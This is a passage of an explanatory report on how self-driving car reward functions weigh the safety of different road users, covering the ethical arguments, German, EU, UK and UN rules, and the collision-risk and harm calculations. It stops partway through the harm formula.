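# Moral weights for different road users in the reward functions of self-driving cars

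## What is a moral weight in a self-driving car's reward?

A self-driving car's software makes the steering, speed and braking choices that a human driver would otherwise make. Engineers can write the rules for those choices by hand or have the software learn them. In reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. For the car to learn to keep people safe, this function has to include their safety as a quantity.

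Making one person safer sometimes puts another at greater risk. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to an oncoming van. A moral weight is a number used in the car's reward function to make such trade-offs. It multiplies the risk to one road user, so a unit of risk to a pedestrian with a weight of 2 lowers the reward twice as much as the same risk to a passenger with a weight of 1. The weight is based on the road user's claim, which is their moral reason to expect safety from the car, and some claims may be stronger than others. Engineers call the car being designed the ego vehicle to distinguish it from surrounding traffic.

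### Learning to drive from a number

A self-driving car approaches a zebra crossing where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the standard loop. At each step, the software receives a description of the scene, called the state, which here consists of the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position. It then chooses an action, such as braking or holding speed. The scene changes, the reward function returns a number, and the loop repeats. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, often by giving each action a probability. The software learns by adjusting the policy until the total of these numbers over the long run stops rising.

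*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) models human drivers, not a self-driving car, but its reward is simple. The simulated driver earns 40 points for getting past the crossing, minus half a point per unit of time. It loses 40 points for a collision and 30 for entering the crossing area without yielding to a nearby pedestrian. Suppose driving through without yielding takes 4 units of time and waiting takes 10. Driving through then earns 38 points before the penalty for not yielding and 8 after it, so the penalty makes waiting, which earns 35, the better choice.

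Without that penalty, only the collision term discourages risky driving. If a crash also forfeits the 38 points, pushing through with a collision probability of p earns 38 − 78p on average, which is more than 35 whenever p is below about 3.8 per cent. A driver trained on the reduced reward would therefore accept a one-in-thirty chance of hitting somebody to save six units of time, even if the designer had never considered that trade-off.

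Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The car learns to maximise the total R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on learned driving, uses a discount factor of 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a reward three seconds ahead keeps about 74 per cent of its value. Braking lowers the reward immediately, while the collision it prevents would come seconds later, so a low discount factor favours braking late.

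The state limits what any weight can do. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that planning methods of this family break down when two situations with different possible futures share one description. A similar limit applies to moral distinctions. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving policy that receives two distances and two relative speeds for each nearby pedestrian or cyclist, but no entry that identifies which of the two the person is. If that car's reward gave pedestrians and cyclists different weights, the policy would have little information with which to apply them.

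Much of the research on driving ethics uses optimising planners, which do not learn. An optimising planner uses a model to predict how the scene will develop. At each step, it searches for the plan that scores lowest on a written cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed), carries out the first part, and plans again from new measurements. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one such planner, which generates many candidate paths, scores each for risk, comfort and progress, and follows the one with the lowest cost.

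A learned policy and an optimising planner address the same underlying decision problem, but a moral weight affects their decisions differently. Most of the computation for a learned policy happens before the car has to make a decision. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) describe the policy as an explicit function of the state, improved through repeated interaction. In an optimising planner, a new weight applies to the very next decision, and an investigator can repeat the calculation afterwards. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, counts that traceability as an advantage over machine learning.

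In a learning planner, a new weight has no effect until someone retrains the policy, and the training must include enough situations where the weight matters. Li and Okhrin found that their risk signal was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, and they had to replay the dangerous moments more often to get the policy to learn from them. So a result from an optimising planner shows which behaviour scores best under a set of weights, but not whether a learning planner would acquire that behaviour.

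### The basic formula

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers they reviewed simply add the terms up; others first multiply each by a weight of its own. Those weights set safety against speed or comfort. Moral weights sit one level down, inside the safety term, and set one person's safety against another's. With traffic rules left out, the basic form is:

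reward = progress + comfort − Σᵢ (wᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ)

The sum covers everyone the car might hurt, including its own passengers. For each person i, pᵢ is the probability of a collision and hᵢ is the harm it would cause them, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimating hᵢ requires a separate model. The product pᵢhᵢ is the risk to that person, and the moral weight wᵢ multiplies that risk. Designers can also put weights elsewhere or limit risk with a separate constraint.

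In an invented example, a self-driving car must pass a pedestrian walking along the edge of a narrow road. Under option A, it stays in its lane and passes close to the pedestrian. Under option B, it swings out towards oncoming traffic, which lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises the risk to the passenger. Progress and comfort are the same under both options, and the passenger's weight is 1.

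| Option | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to passenger | Weighted total, pedestrian weight 1 | Weighted total, pedestrian weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass close | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| B: swing out | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Suppose option A carries a risk of 0.010 for the pedestrian and 0.002 for the passenger, while option B carries 0.002 for the pedestrian and 0.014 for the passenger. With equal weights of 1, the car picks A, because its total of 0.012 is less than B's 0.016. With a pedestrian weight of 2, it picks B, because 0.018 is less than 0.022. The choice changes at a pedestrian weight w of 1.5, where the totals are equal: 0.010w + 0.002 = 0.002w + 0.014. This is also the ratio of the risk B adds for the passenger (0.012) to the risk it removes from the pedestrian (0.008). The pedestrian weight is in effect an exchange rate, the most passenger risk the car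 will add for each unit of pedestrian risk it removes.

Option B carries a third more unweighted risk than option A (0.016 against 0.012), so a designer who sets the pedestrian's weight at 2 is choosing more total expected harm in order to reduce the pedestrian's expected harm. That choice may be right, but the designer needs to justify it.

The example also shows that one decision reveals little about a weight, since the car does the same thing here at 1.6 and at 100. Its choices at those two weights would differ only where the trade-off is less favourable to the pedestrian. Other terms in the reward also shift the threshold. If swinging out also lost progress worth 0.002, the car would change its choice at 1.75. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the ranking of people unchanged but make the car far more cautious, because all risk would count for more against progress.

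### Weights that nobody wrote down

A reward function with no stated moral weights still contains implicit ones. In *Beyond Policy Support*, the car receives a flat −5 if it collides with anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre. This penalty is the same however much harm a collision does, so w × h in the formula is constant and the weight falls as the harm rises. If a given collision would hurt a pedestrian ten times as badly as a van driver, each unit of harm to the pedestrian counts for a tenth as much. Abouelazm and colleagues object that such a penalty treats a slow bump the same as hitting pedestrians at speed.

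Penalties that vary with the victim carry a ratio whether or not anyone defends it. Li and Okhrin state that their ethical risk measure treats all road users equally. The ordinary driving reward in the same system, however, deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, a ratio of 1.5 per collision. (Leaving the road also costs 15.)

Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent that gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000, being hit by an oncoming vehicle 20,000 and being hit by a large truck 5,000. Each magnitude is multiplied by the event's probability. At the table's probabilities, the risk of hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 1, the same as a ten per cent chance of losing a useful camera view. Goodall cautions that the numbers are only examples. A reader can't tell from the table how much of the fivefold gap between the pedestrian and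 the oncoming vehicle reflects worse injury and how much reflects a stronger moral claim.

Hidden weights can also enter through the car's input. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), on emergency braking, adapts a method of summarising the scene that originally weighted each object by its size. This is backwards for a car meant to avoid pedestrians, who are the smallest things on the road. The revised version gives a weight of 1.0 to a pedestrian on the road, 0.5 to a pedestrian on the pavement, 0.5 to a car and 0.75 to a truck. But not every number attached to a road user is a moral weight. The truck scores higher than the car because it blocks the view, not because its driver matters more.

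An experiment in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) comes closest to showing the effect in behaviour. It retrained three learning planners in a driving simulator with every collision penalty set to zero. VLM-RL, whose reward came from a fixed text goal about car accidents, had the lowest rate of vehicle collisions, 0.17, but the most collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, about 608 over training. The paper's proposed planner, whose reward accounts for how a scene develops over time, had 476 such collisions. A third planner, rewarded for smooth driving, had 556 and hit vehicles in about four out of five episodes.

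The unequal treatment may have arisen because the goal was about cars, or because of how episodes ended. Hitting a vehicle ended the episode and cut off all later reward, while hitting a person outside a vehicle did not. The experiment therefore penalized vehicle crashes even with the explicit penalties set to zero. With three training runs per planner and a spread of about 175 around the figure of 476, the ranking is suggestive at best. Under either explanation, the unequal treatment came from design choices that nobody had labelled as weights.

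### Ordinary driving

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose who dies. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects that a car makes a long sequence of choices from incomplete sensor readings, not one choice with known results, and that the value judgements lie in the objectives engineers give it. The weighted formula applies to both unavoidable crashes and routine driving. In an unavoidable crash, the collision probabilities are near 1, so the car's choice depends almost entirely on the harms and weights. In routine driving, the probabilities are tiny, but the same weights still influence how much room the car leaves, how fast it passes and whether it yields.

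Goodall describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Edging away from the truck lowers the total risk, because a crash with the small car would be less severe. If self-driving cars do this over millions of miles, drivers of small cars will have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone's consent.

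Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured such shifts in 683 simulated scenarios, using an optimising planner that does not learn. They compared three cost functions, which amount to putting all the weight on the ego vehicle's risk, putting it all on everyone else's, or splitting it evenly between the two. In one T-junction scenario, the car that minimised only its own risk turned left ahead of the approaching traffic, while under the other two settings it stopped and let a vehicle pass. Any waiting driver would notice this change, though it involved no crash. Across the scenarios, moving from the first setting to the even split raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered that of each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the percentages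 would probably differ on a real road.

### Two meanings of "protected"

The word "protected" is confusing in this field because its two senses often apply to opposite people. Geisslinger and colleagues use it in the physical sense, so people in cars and trucks are protected and pedestrians and cyclists are not. In a discussion of claims, the protected person is more naturally the one to whom the car owes more care, who may well be the pedestrian. This report uses "shielded" for the physical sense, "vulnerable road user" for a person in traffic without a vehicle body around them, and "more protected party" for whoever the designer gives the stronger claim. A truck driver with a green light would be both shielded and the more protected party if the designer held that the driver had a stronger claim than a cyclist riding through a red light.

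The two ideas also enter the formula in different places, since being shielded lowers the harm, h, while a stronger claim raises the weight, w. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that when a car and a bicycle collide, the cyclist fares far worse than the people in the car. The same collision therefore carries very different risks for each, and even equal weights push the car to take more care around the cyclist. In the example on the narrow road, the pedestrian's 0.010 already reflected the lack of a vehicle's protection, and the weight of 2 was applied on top of that. Such a weight needs a justification other than fragility, because otherwise fragility is counted twice.

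### Fixed or changing weights

So far each weight has been a constant. A car with constant weights will still slow down as it nears a cyclist, because p and h depend on distances and speeds, so the risk changes from second to second. With a situation-dependent weight, the software also computes w from the current scene. A cyclist's weight might be 2 at all times, or it might rise from 1 to 2 as the car gets closer and fall back once the nearest road user is someone with a weaker claim. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the best weights may vary with the context or the manoeuvre, but none of the papers they reviewed had adapted its reward to the driving context. Whether moral weights should also vary is an open design question, and the answer depends partly on why one person's claim would be stronger than another's.

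## Why might one road user's safety count for more than another's, and does the law allow it?

The harm estimate already accounts for fragility, so giving one road user a higher weight needs a separate reason. Writers on driving ethics have proposed greater likely injury, not having chosen or created the risk, a special duty to the car's passengers, fault, and age. These reasons can conflict. For example, passengers may be owed special protection as the car's customers, but their journey also endangers others, which is a reason to give the people outside the car more weight.

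### What equal treatment requires

The simplest position is to give everyone a weight of 1. In German legal thought, this position rests on the principle of human dignity. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"), the legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) writes that this principle forbids treating a person as a mere means and that all people have equal worth. If the law let algorithms make life-and-death decisions, people could think the law endorses valuing some lives above others.

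Equal weights do not lead to equal safety, though. In the earlier example of the narrow road, a car with equal weights passed close to the pedestrian, which gave the pedestrian a risk of 0.010 and the passenger a risk of 0.002. Suppose the car could also swing out halfway, which would give each of them a risk of 0.0065. Equal weights would still favour the close pass, because its total risk of 0.012 is lower than 0.013. With a pedestrian weight of 1.5, the car would swing out halfway, because the weighted total for that option is 0.01625, while the other two options both come to 0.017.

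A designer who believes that everyone deserves the same protection can give the pedestrian a higher weight for that reason. The dispute is over whether to equalise the value of a unit of risk or the level of safety people end up with. Equal weights have one clear advantage, because they minimise total expected harm.

### Injury, and who brings the danger

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, hold that a pedestrian's claim may be stronger than a passenger's if a collision would injure the pedestrian more seriously. By itself, this is no reason to raise w, because h already reflects how serious each injury is. The strength of each person's claim matters more when the car must weigh a large harm to one person against small harms to several.

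Suppose a crash is certain, and the car can either do harm of 0.9 to one pedestrian or harm of 0.2 to each of five passengers. Under the basic formula with equal weights, the passengers' harms add up to 1.0, so the car hits the pedestrian. Evans and colleagues rule out adding different people's claims. They draw on the "competing claims" model from the ethics of distribution, which compares people one at a time. No passenger would suffer more than 0.2, so the pedestrian, who would suffer 0.9, has the strongest claim.

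A moral weight can only imitate a refusal to add up harms across people. To put the pedestrian first, the pedestrian's weight would have to be above 1.11 against five passengers in a car and above 11.1 against fifty in a bus, so no fixed number works for every vehicle. Refusing to add also gets harder to defend as the bus fills up, since at some point enough broken bones seem to matter more than one death. A designer who uses a weighted sum has already taken a side in this argument, because the sum adds together harms to different people.

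A better reason for a higher w is that some people did not choose or create the danger. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed, stated that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, reach a similar rule by asking what would be fair. Bystanders may not know about the danger and may never have agreed to be part of it. One way to apply the rule would be to bar the car from the pavement in every situation, which would be a constraint rather than a weight.

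This ground does not count fragility twice, since neither p nor h reflects who created the danger. The difficulty is deciding who is involved. A person standing on the pavement is clearly a bystander, but a person on a zebra crossing is taking part in traffic while bringing almost no danger to anyone else. If the amount of danger matters, the ground becomes a sliding scale from trucks through cars and bicycles to pedestrians.

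The scale fits types of road user better than it fits individuals. A small child in the back seat did not choose the trip, and a bus passenger adds very little danger to the road, but a weight for "vehicle occupants" would treat both like the person who ordered the ride.

### Passengers

Most people would expect a car to protect the people inside it, and Evans and colleagues take this expectation seriously. A passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, much as she would if she were driving, and never putting her or her family first would ignore how much those ties matter to her. They therefore treat being the passenger as one morally relevant fact alongside everyone's welfare, but they reject making the passenger's interest the only consideration.

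The argument for favoring passengers is strongest for a parent in the family car. A robotaxi passenger is a stranger to the operator, who owes them care under a contract. But a contract between two parties doesn't normally reduce what either owes to a third, such as a cyclist.

If every self-driving car gave its own passengers a weight of 2, people would be safer when riding in one and less safe when walking or cycling near one. Those who mostly ride would be safer overall, while those who can't afford to ride would only face the added risk.

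### Fault

Suppose a cyclist rides through a red light into the path of a car that has right of way. Many people feel that the cyclist now has a weaker claim to safety. The best support for this view comes from treating traffic rules as an agreement about whose claim gives way. Evans and colleagues describe the traffic code as society's way of settling conflicting claims in normal driving. They want the car to follow it even when a crash is unavoidable, because otherwise whoever loses out could fairly complain. Their rule is about the car's own conduct, but if right of way is a fair settlement, the cyclist has taken something that belonged to someone else under it.

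Even if a cyclist who runs a red light has a weaker claim to protection, that doesn't settle how much weaker. The normal penalty is a fine, whereas a weight of 0.5 would make the cyclist's death count for half as much as anyone else's. The car may also detect the red light and the bicycle, but it can't detect whether the brakes failed or whether the rider is a frightened ten-year-old. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving raises the same difficulty about drivers who kill one person to save others. Courts judge such acts afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account, and programmers cannot readily turn those judgements into instructions written in advance.

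Someone who has just broken a traffic rule may be more likely to do something else unexpected, which raises the collision probability p. If p doubles while the moral weight w on that person's safety halves, their weighted risk stays the same and the car takes as much care as before. A designer who lowers w for rule-breakers without also raising the estimate of p would make the car less careful around people whose movements may be harder to predict.

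### Age

Age might affect how much a road user's safety counts for three reasons. Older people are more likely to be badly hurt or killed in a collision, which affects the harm term, h. Children can't judge traffic well, which affects the probability of a collision, p, and also weakens any argument that their safety should count less when they are at fault. The third reason is that a child has more life ahead, or that society would prefer to save the child. Only this reason concerns the moral weight, w, and it is the hardest to reconcile with equal worth.

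Evans and colleagues warn that the first and last reasons are easy to confuse. Some cultures value the elderly highly and others favour the young, so a survey about whom to spare would give different results in different places, even though old people are more frail in all of them. A designer who takes an age preference from a survey and also uses age in the injury model may count frailty twice, because the respondents could have had it in mind.

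The German commission rejected distinctions by age in unavoidable accidents. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* interviews one of its members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". This is an incomplete argument for equal weights, because a programmer who sets every weight to 1 has also made a decision that affects who lives. The stronger argument is that a programmer could defend only equal weights to each person at risk.

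### Claims and valences

Ethical Valence Theory, which Evans and colleagues proposed in 2020, separates the moral reasons for unequal treatment from the social ones. Every road user has a claim on the car, and the strength of that claim depends on how badly the collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, a rank that expresses how socially acceptable it is to favour their claim. A further rule, the moral profile, balances the claims of the passengers against those of people outside the car. In this first version, the car uses the procedure only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule.

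They illustrate valences with a sample hierarchy built from two features, age and type of road user:

| Class | Age group | Type of road user |
|---|---|---|
| A | Young (0–18) | Pedestrian |
| B | Old (65 and over) | Pedestrian |
| C | Young | Vehicle passenger |
| D | Old | Vehicle passenger |
| E | Adult (18–65) | Pedestrian |
| F | Adult | Vehicle passenger |

The order relies on survey findings that people in Western countries prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. Age affects the ranking more than the type of road user. An adult on foot (E) ranks below a 70-year-old in a car (D), even though the adult has no vehicle for protection. The ranking does not include cyclists. For vehicles and groups, the side with more people in the high classes has priority, so a car carrying C and D outranks one carrying C and F. The valences therefore depend partly on the number of people, although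 the theory forbids adding up their claims.

The hierarchy also ranks road users from A to F but doesn't set how much more one group should count than another. A designer could turn the letters into weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, or into 1.05, 1.04 and so on down to 1.00, and both sets would follow the hierarchy exactly. The first would let the car add up to six units of risk to an adult passenger to remove one unit from a child on foot, while the second would hardly ever change what the car does.

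Evans and colleagues call their work a "what if" study and do not prescribe any of these settings. They expect most valence criteria to stay controversial, and they ask what should happen if the survey data behind a ranking threatens people's civil or human rights. They also say the harm estimates are rough, since the car has no data on how its passengers are sitting or how strong another vehicle's body is. Given these caveats, the A-to-F table illustrates the method but is a poor source of numbers for a reward function.

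Evans and colleagues shift their emphasis in a 2023 paper, arguing that the car does no moral reasoning because a computer manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean. They imagine a coffee machine that gives free drinks to young men but never to old women. The machine has no opinion about women or age, but its behaviour is discriminatory, and the people who built it have to correct it. Similarly, a driving policy trained with a pedestrian weight of 2 has learned to maximise a number without access to the reasons for that weight.

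Designers would have to answer for the weights even if the claim that machines understand nothing were false. If a future driving system could follow a moral argument, its designers would still have chosen the reward that shaped it. The 2020 paper had already divided the work this way, with people choosing the principle and the car applying it.

Evans and colleagues also insist in 2023 that a valence should account for vulnerability, fairness or liability where considering physical harm alone would lead to an unacceptable decision, and that it does not measure popularity. But their examples of valence criteria still include age groups and genders, and it is hard to see which idea of fairness would give men and women different weights. The theory allows such criteria but provides no test for which ones to include.

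### The helmet case

Weights can also turn sensible precautions into a disadvantage. In 2014, Goodall described a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. As Evans and colleagues retell the case, hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm, but it targets the person who took care and gives other riders a reason not to wear helmets. Hitting the rider without a helmet looks like punishment, and that rider has less protection.

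Equal weights do not stop a car from targeting a helmeted rider, because the helmet lowers the estimated harm. If a crash would do harm of 0.4 to the helmeted rider and 0.8 to an unhelmeted one, a car with both weights at 1 will always hit the helmeted rider. It would hit the other rider only if the helmeted rider's weight rose above 2, and it would then do twice the necessary harm. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to leave helmets out of the decision. Both riders would then get the same h in the formula, so the car would not target anyone for being careful, but it would sometimes do an extra 0.4 of harm.

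The part of the objection about the incentive to wear a helmet is probably weak, because crashes in which a self-driving car chooses between two motorcyclists would be extremely rare, and a helmet helps in every other kind of crash. The unfairness to the careful rider, however, doesn't depend on how often such crashes happen.

The objection applies less clearly to a lower weight for shielded car occupants. They too are better protected than the person outside, and a low weight sends risk towards them for that reason. But unlike a helmet, the car body that protects them also injures pedestrians. Evans and colleagues cite crash research showing that large SUVs protect their own passengers but are dangerous to other vehicles. If a lower weight nudged a few people towards smaller cars or walking, others would be safer, whereas riders who give up their helmets put themselves at greater risk.

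The answer therefore depends on why the designer gives occupants a lower weight. If the reason is that their vehicle shields them, the weight repeats the helmet mistake and counts the shielding twice. The objection largely doesn't apply if the reason is that their vehicle brings the danger, but it applies again when the choice is between two cars. Steering towards the newer car because it has better airbags would penalise a family for buying them, which is almost exactly the same as the helmet case.

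### German rules

Germany has the most detailed rules on this subject. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued twenty rules in 2017, and according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted an action plan to implement them that August. Under rule 5, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. For unavoidable accidents, rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It also states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which is in tension with the ban on offsetting.

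The commission's rules are guidance, but the German Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), is binding. Parliament extended it to driverless cars in 2021 and last amended it in May 2026. Section 1e requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, the system must consider their importance and put human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

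The Act therefore rules out the sample hierarchy of Ethical Valence Theory in such emergencies, because the hierarchy uses age. Without age, its six classes merge into two, pedestrians and vehicle passengers. It is less certain whether the Act allows even these two. Evans and colleagues read the commission's ban as leaving room for categories based on circumstances, such as cyclist and pedestrian, and they think a ranking by vulnerability may be allowed. A good argument for this reading is that people stop being pedestrians when they get into a car, but their age and gender stay the same. However, a lawyer could argue from human dignity that any fixed ranking of whose life to save is suspect, even one based on circumstances.

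Courts have had few chances to settle the legal question. The German parliament's research service reports in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that manufacturers have not yet introduced highly automated cars in significant numbers.

German law forbids a self-driving car from giving people outside it less weight than its passengers when it could save the passengers' lives only by endangering those people. The rule is in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the regulation on approving and operating these cars. It sets no upper limit on an outsider's weight, so if a passenger's weight in the formula is 1, the rule permits a pedestrian weight of 2 but not 0.5. The car's special duty to its passengers, whatever its moral merits, therefore can't legally justify giving them more weight in such an emergency.

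Outside emergencies, the rules allow much more discretion. The regulation requires the car to weigh the risks to everyone affected and choose a suitable manoeuvre, but it sets no numerical weights. It also requires the car to obey special speed rules near schools and at bus stops. These rules give children extra protection where they are likely to be, without requiring the car to estimate anyone's age.

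That approach suits a learned policy particularly well, because training usually produces one policy for both routine driving and emergencies. A higher weight for children, added to make the car gentler around them, would also apply when a collision became unavoidable, which the Act forbids. A weight that depends on being near a school avoids this conflict but does not cover children elsewhere.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

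In 2020, an independent expert group advising the European Commission published non-binding recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group recommended that developers redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. Cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else. This argument from equal safety supports treating types of road user differently in ordinary driving. For unavoidable crashes, the group wanted the car's behaviour to follow from the way it distributes risk all the time, and did not propose a ranking of victims.

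Since January 2022, Great Britain's Highway Code has included a hierarchy of road users that places those most at risk in a collision at the top, beginning with pedestrians. Under rule H1, people in charge of the vehicles that can do the greatest harm bear the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger to others. Drivers of heavy goods vehicles therefore have more responsibility than car drivers, and cyclists have some responsibility towards pedestrians. Breaking this rule is not an offence in itself, but a court can take it into account.

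The hierarchy supports a higher weight for vulnerable road users, based on who brings the danger. But it was written for human drivers and gives no numerical weights. It also leaves everyone responsible for their own and other people's safety, so it doesn't justify ignoring a van driver's safety whenever a cyclist is near.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the main British statute on self-driving cars. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act neither sets nor forbids weights for types of road user. Since we would expect a careful and competent driver to follow the Highway Code, its hierarchy of road users could well influence how regulators judge a car. In 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

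A United Nations vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One of the two instruments, a UN regulation on approving such vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. A second committee established the other instrument, a parallel global technical regulation, in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

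According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the car is safe (the "safety case"), and monitoring of the car on the road. The manufacturer also has to show that the car complies with the applicable traffic rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. None of these duties specifies how a car should divide risk between a pedestrian and a passenger. A manufacturer that gives pedestrians a higher weight would presumably have to justify the choice in its safety case and then check it against national law. In Germany, that means removing anything that depends on the pedestrian's personal characteristics.

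## How is harm to each road user turned into a number?

A moral weight multiplies a risk, so for every path the car might take, the software first needs a collision probability p and a harm h for each person near the car. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) details the calculation for the optimising planner that he and his colleagues built. The planner generates new two-second candidate paths every tenth of a second. Li and Okhrin use much of the same calculation to train a learning planner.

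### Predicting where people will be

Geisslinger's planner uses a neural network to predict where other road users will be. The network takes up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the positions of surrounding traffic and a map. For each tenth of a second ahead, it outputs an expected position and the uncertainty around it. Together these describe a range of possible positions, with those closest to the expected position the most likely.

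Li and Okhrin use a similar network for vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, they take the path each person followed in the recorded traffic and add random noise. Their risk figures for pedestrians and cyclists therefore depend on knowledge of the future that a car on a real road wouldn't have.

### Collision probability

To get p, Geisslinger's planner adds up the part of the cloud that lies inside the ego vehicle's outline. Li and Okhrin use a quicker method. Their software first draws one box around the ego vehicle's planned position and another around the other road user's expected position. If the boxes don't overlap, p is zero.

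If they do overlap, the software measures the distance between the two positions and scales it by the uncertainty to get D, the Mahalanobis distance. When the uncertainty is the same in every direction, D is the ordinary distance divided by the standard deviation. p is then e^(−D²/2), which is 0.61 when D is 1, 0.14 when D is 2 and 0.01 when D is 3.

The two methods can disagree badly. Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and the prediction for a pedestrian has a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction. Treating the pedestrian as a point for the first method gives these values:

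| Pedestrian's expected position | p from the part of the cloud inside the car's outline | p from the overlap check and scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the car | 0.26 | 1 |
| One metre from the car's side | 0.17 | 0 |

The zero matters most in ordinary driving. A car that plans to pass a metre from a pedestrian may well hit them if they step sideways, but the overlap check sets that risk to zero before any weight applies, so the weighted risk is zero whether the pedestrian's weight is 2 or 100. This may partly explain why Li and Okhrin's risk signal was close to zero most of the time.

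In Geisslinger's method, the cloud can spread into places where a road user can't go, which leaves too little of it on the road, so he expects the planner to underestimate p. The method also covers only errors in predicting movement, not errors in detecting or locating people, so it assigns no p to a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed.

### One risk for the whole path

The software multiplies p by h at each moment along the path. Suppose a cyclist has a p of 0.01 and an h of 0.20 one second ahead, and a p of 0.03 and an h of 0.10 half a second later. The risks are 0.002 and 0.003. Both planners assign the path its highest risk, here 0.003. Adding the risks would count the same possible crash many times, because a cyclist who is in the car's way at 1.4 seconds is probably still there at 1.5.

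However, the maximum ignores how long the risk lasts. A plan to drive beside the cyclist for two seconds at a steady risk of 0.003 scores the same as a plan that reaches 0.003 for an instant. In Li and Okhrin's training, the maxima from successive plans add up, so a longer pass still receives a larger total penalty. An optimising planner that scores one plan at a time lacks this correction.

### Harm from a change in velocity

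Some reward functions include no estimate of harm. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues train a policy with a collision penalty that depends only on the car's own speed. The penalty doubles between a standstill and top speed, regardless of the other party's speed, mass or lack of protection.

Geisslinger and colleagues estimate the harm to each party separately, starting from the velocity change, Δv. This is how much the crash changes a road user's velocity. For two road users, A and B:

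Δv of A = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × relative speed

The relative speed depends on both speeds, v_A and v_B, and on the angle α between the two directions of travel. It equals √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A·v_B·cos α). The formula follows from the conservation of momentum if the two bodies move together after the impact. The lighter party undergoes most of the change, as two crashes at a relative speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h) show:

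| Crash | Velocity change of the lighter party | Velocity change of the heavier party |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 kg car and 80 kg pedestrian | 9.5 m/s (pedestrian) | 0.48 m/s (car) |
| 16,000 kg truck and 1,600 kg car | 9.1 m/s (car) | 0.91 m/s (truck) |

According to the European Commission, a heavy goods vehicle can easily weigh 20 times as much as a car. In a collision between two such vehicles, the car undergoes 95 per cent of the total change in velocity, the same share as the pedestrian in the first crash.

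The same velocity change is less dangerous inside a car, so the model needs a further step. Geisslinger and colleagues convert Δv into harm with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

h = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

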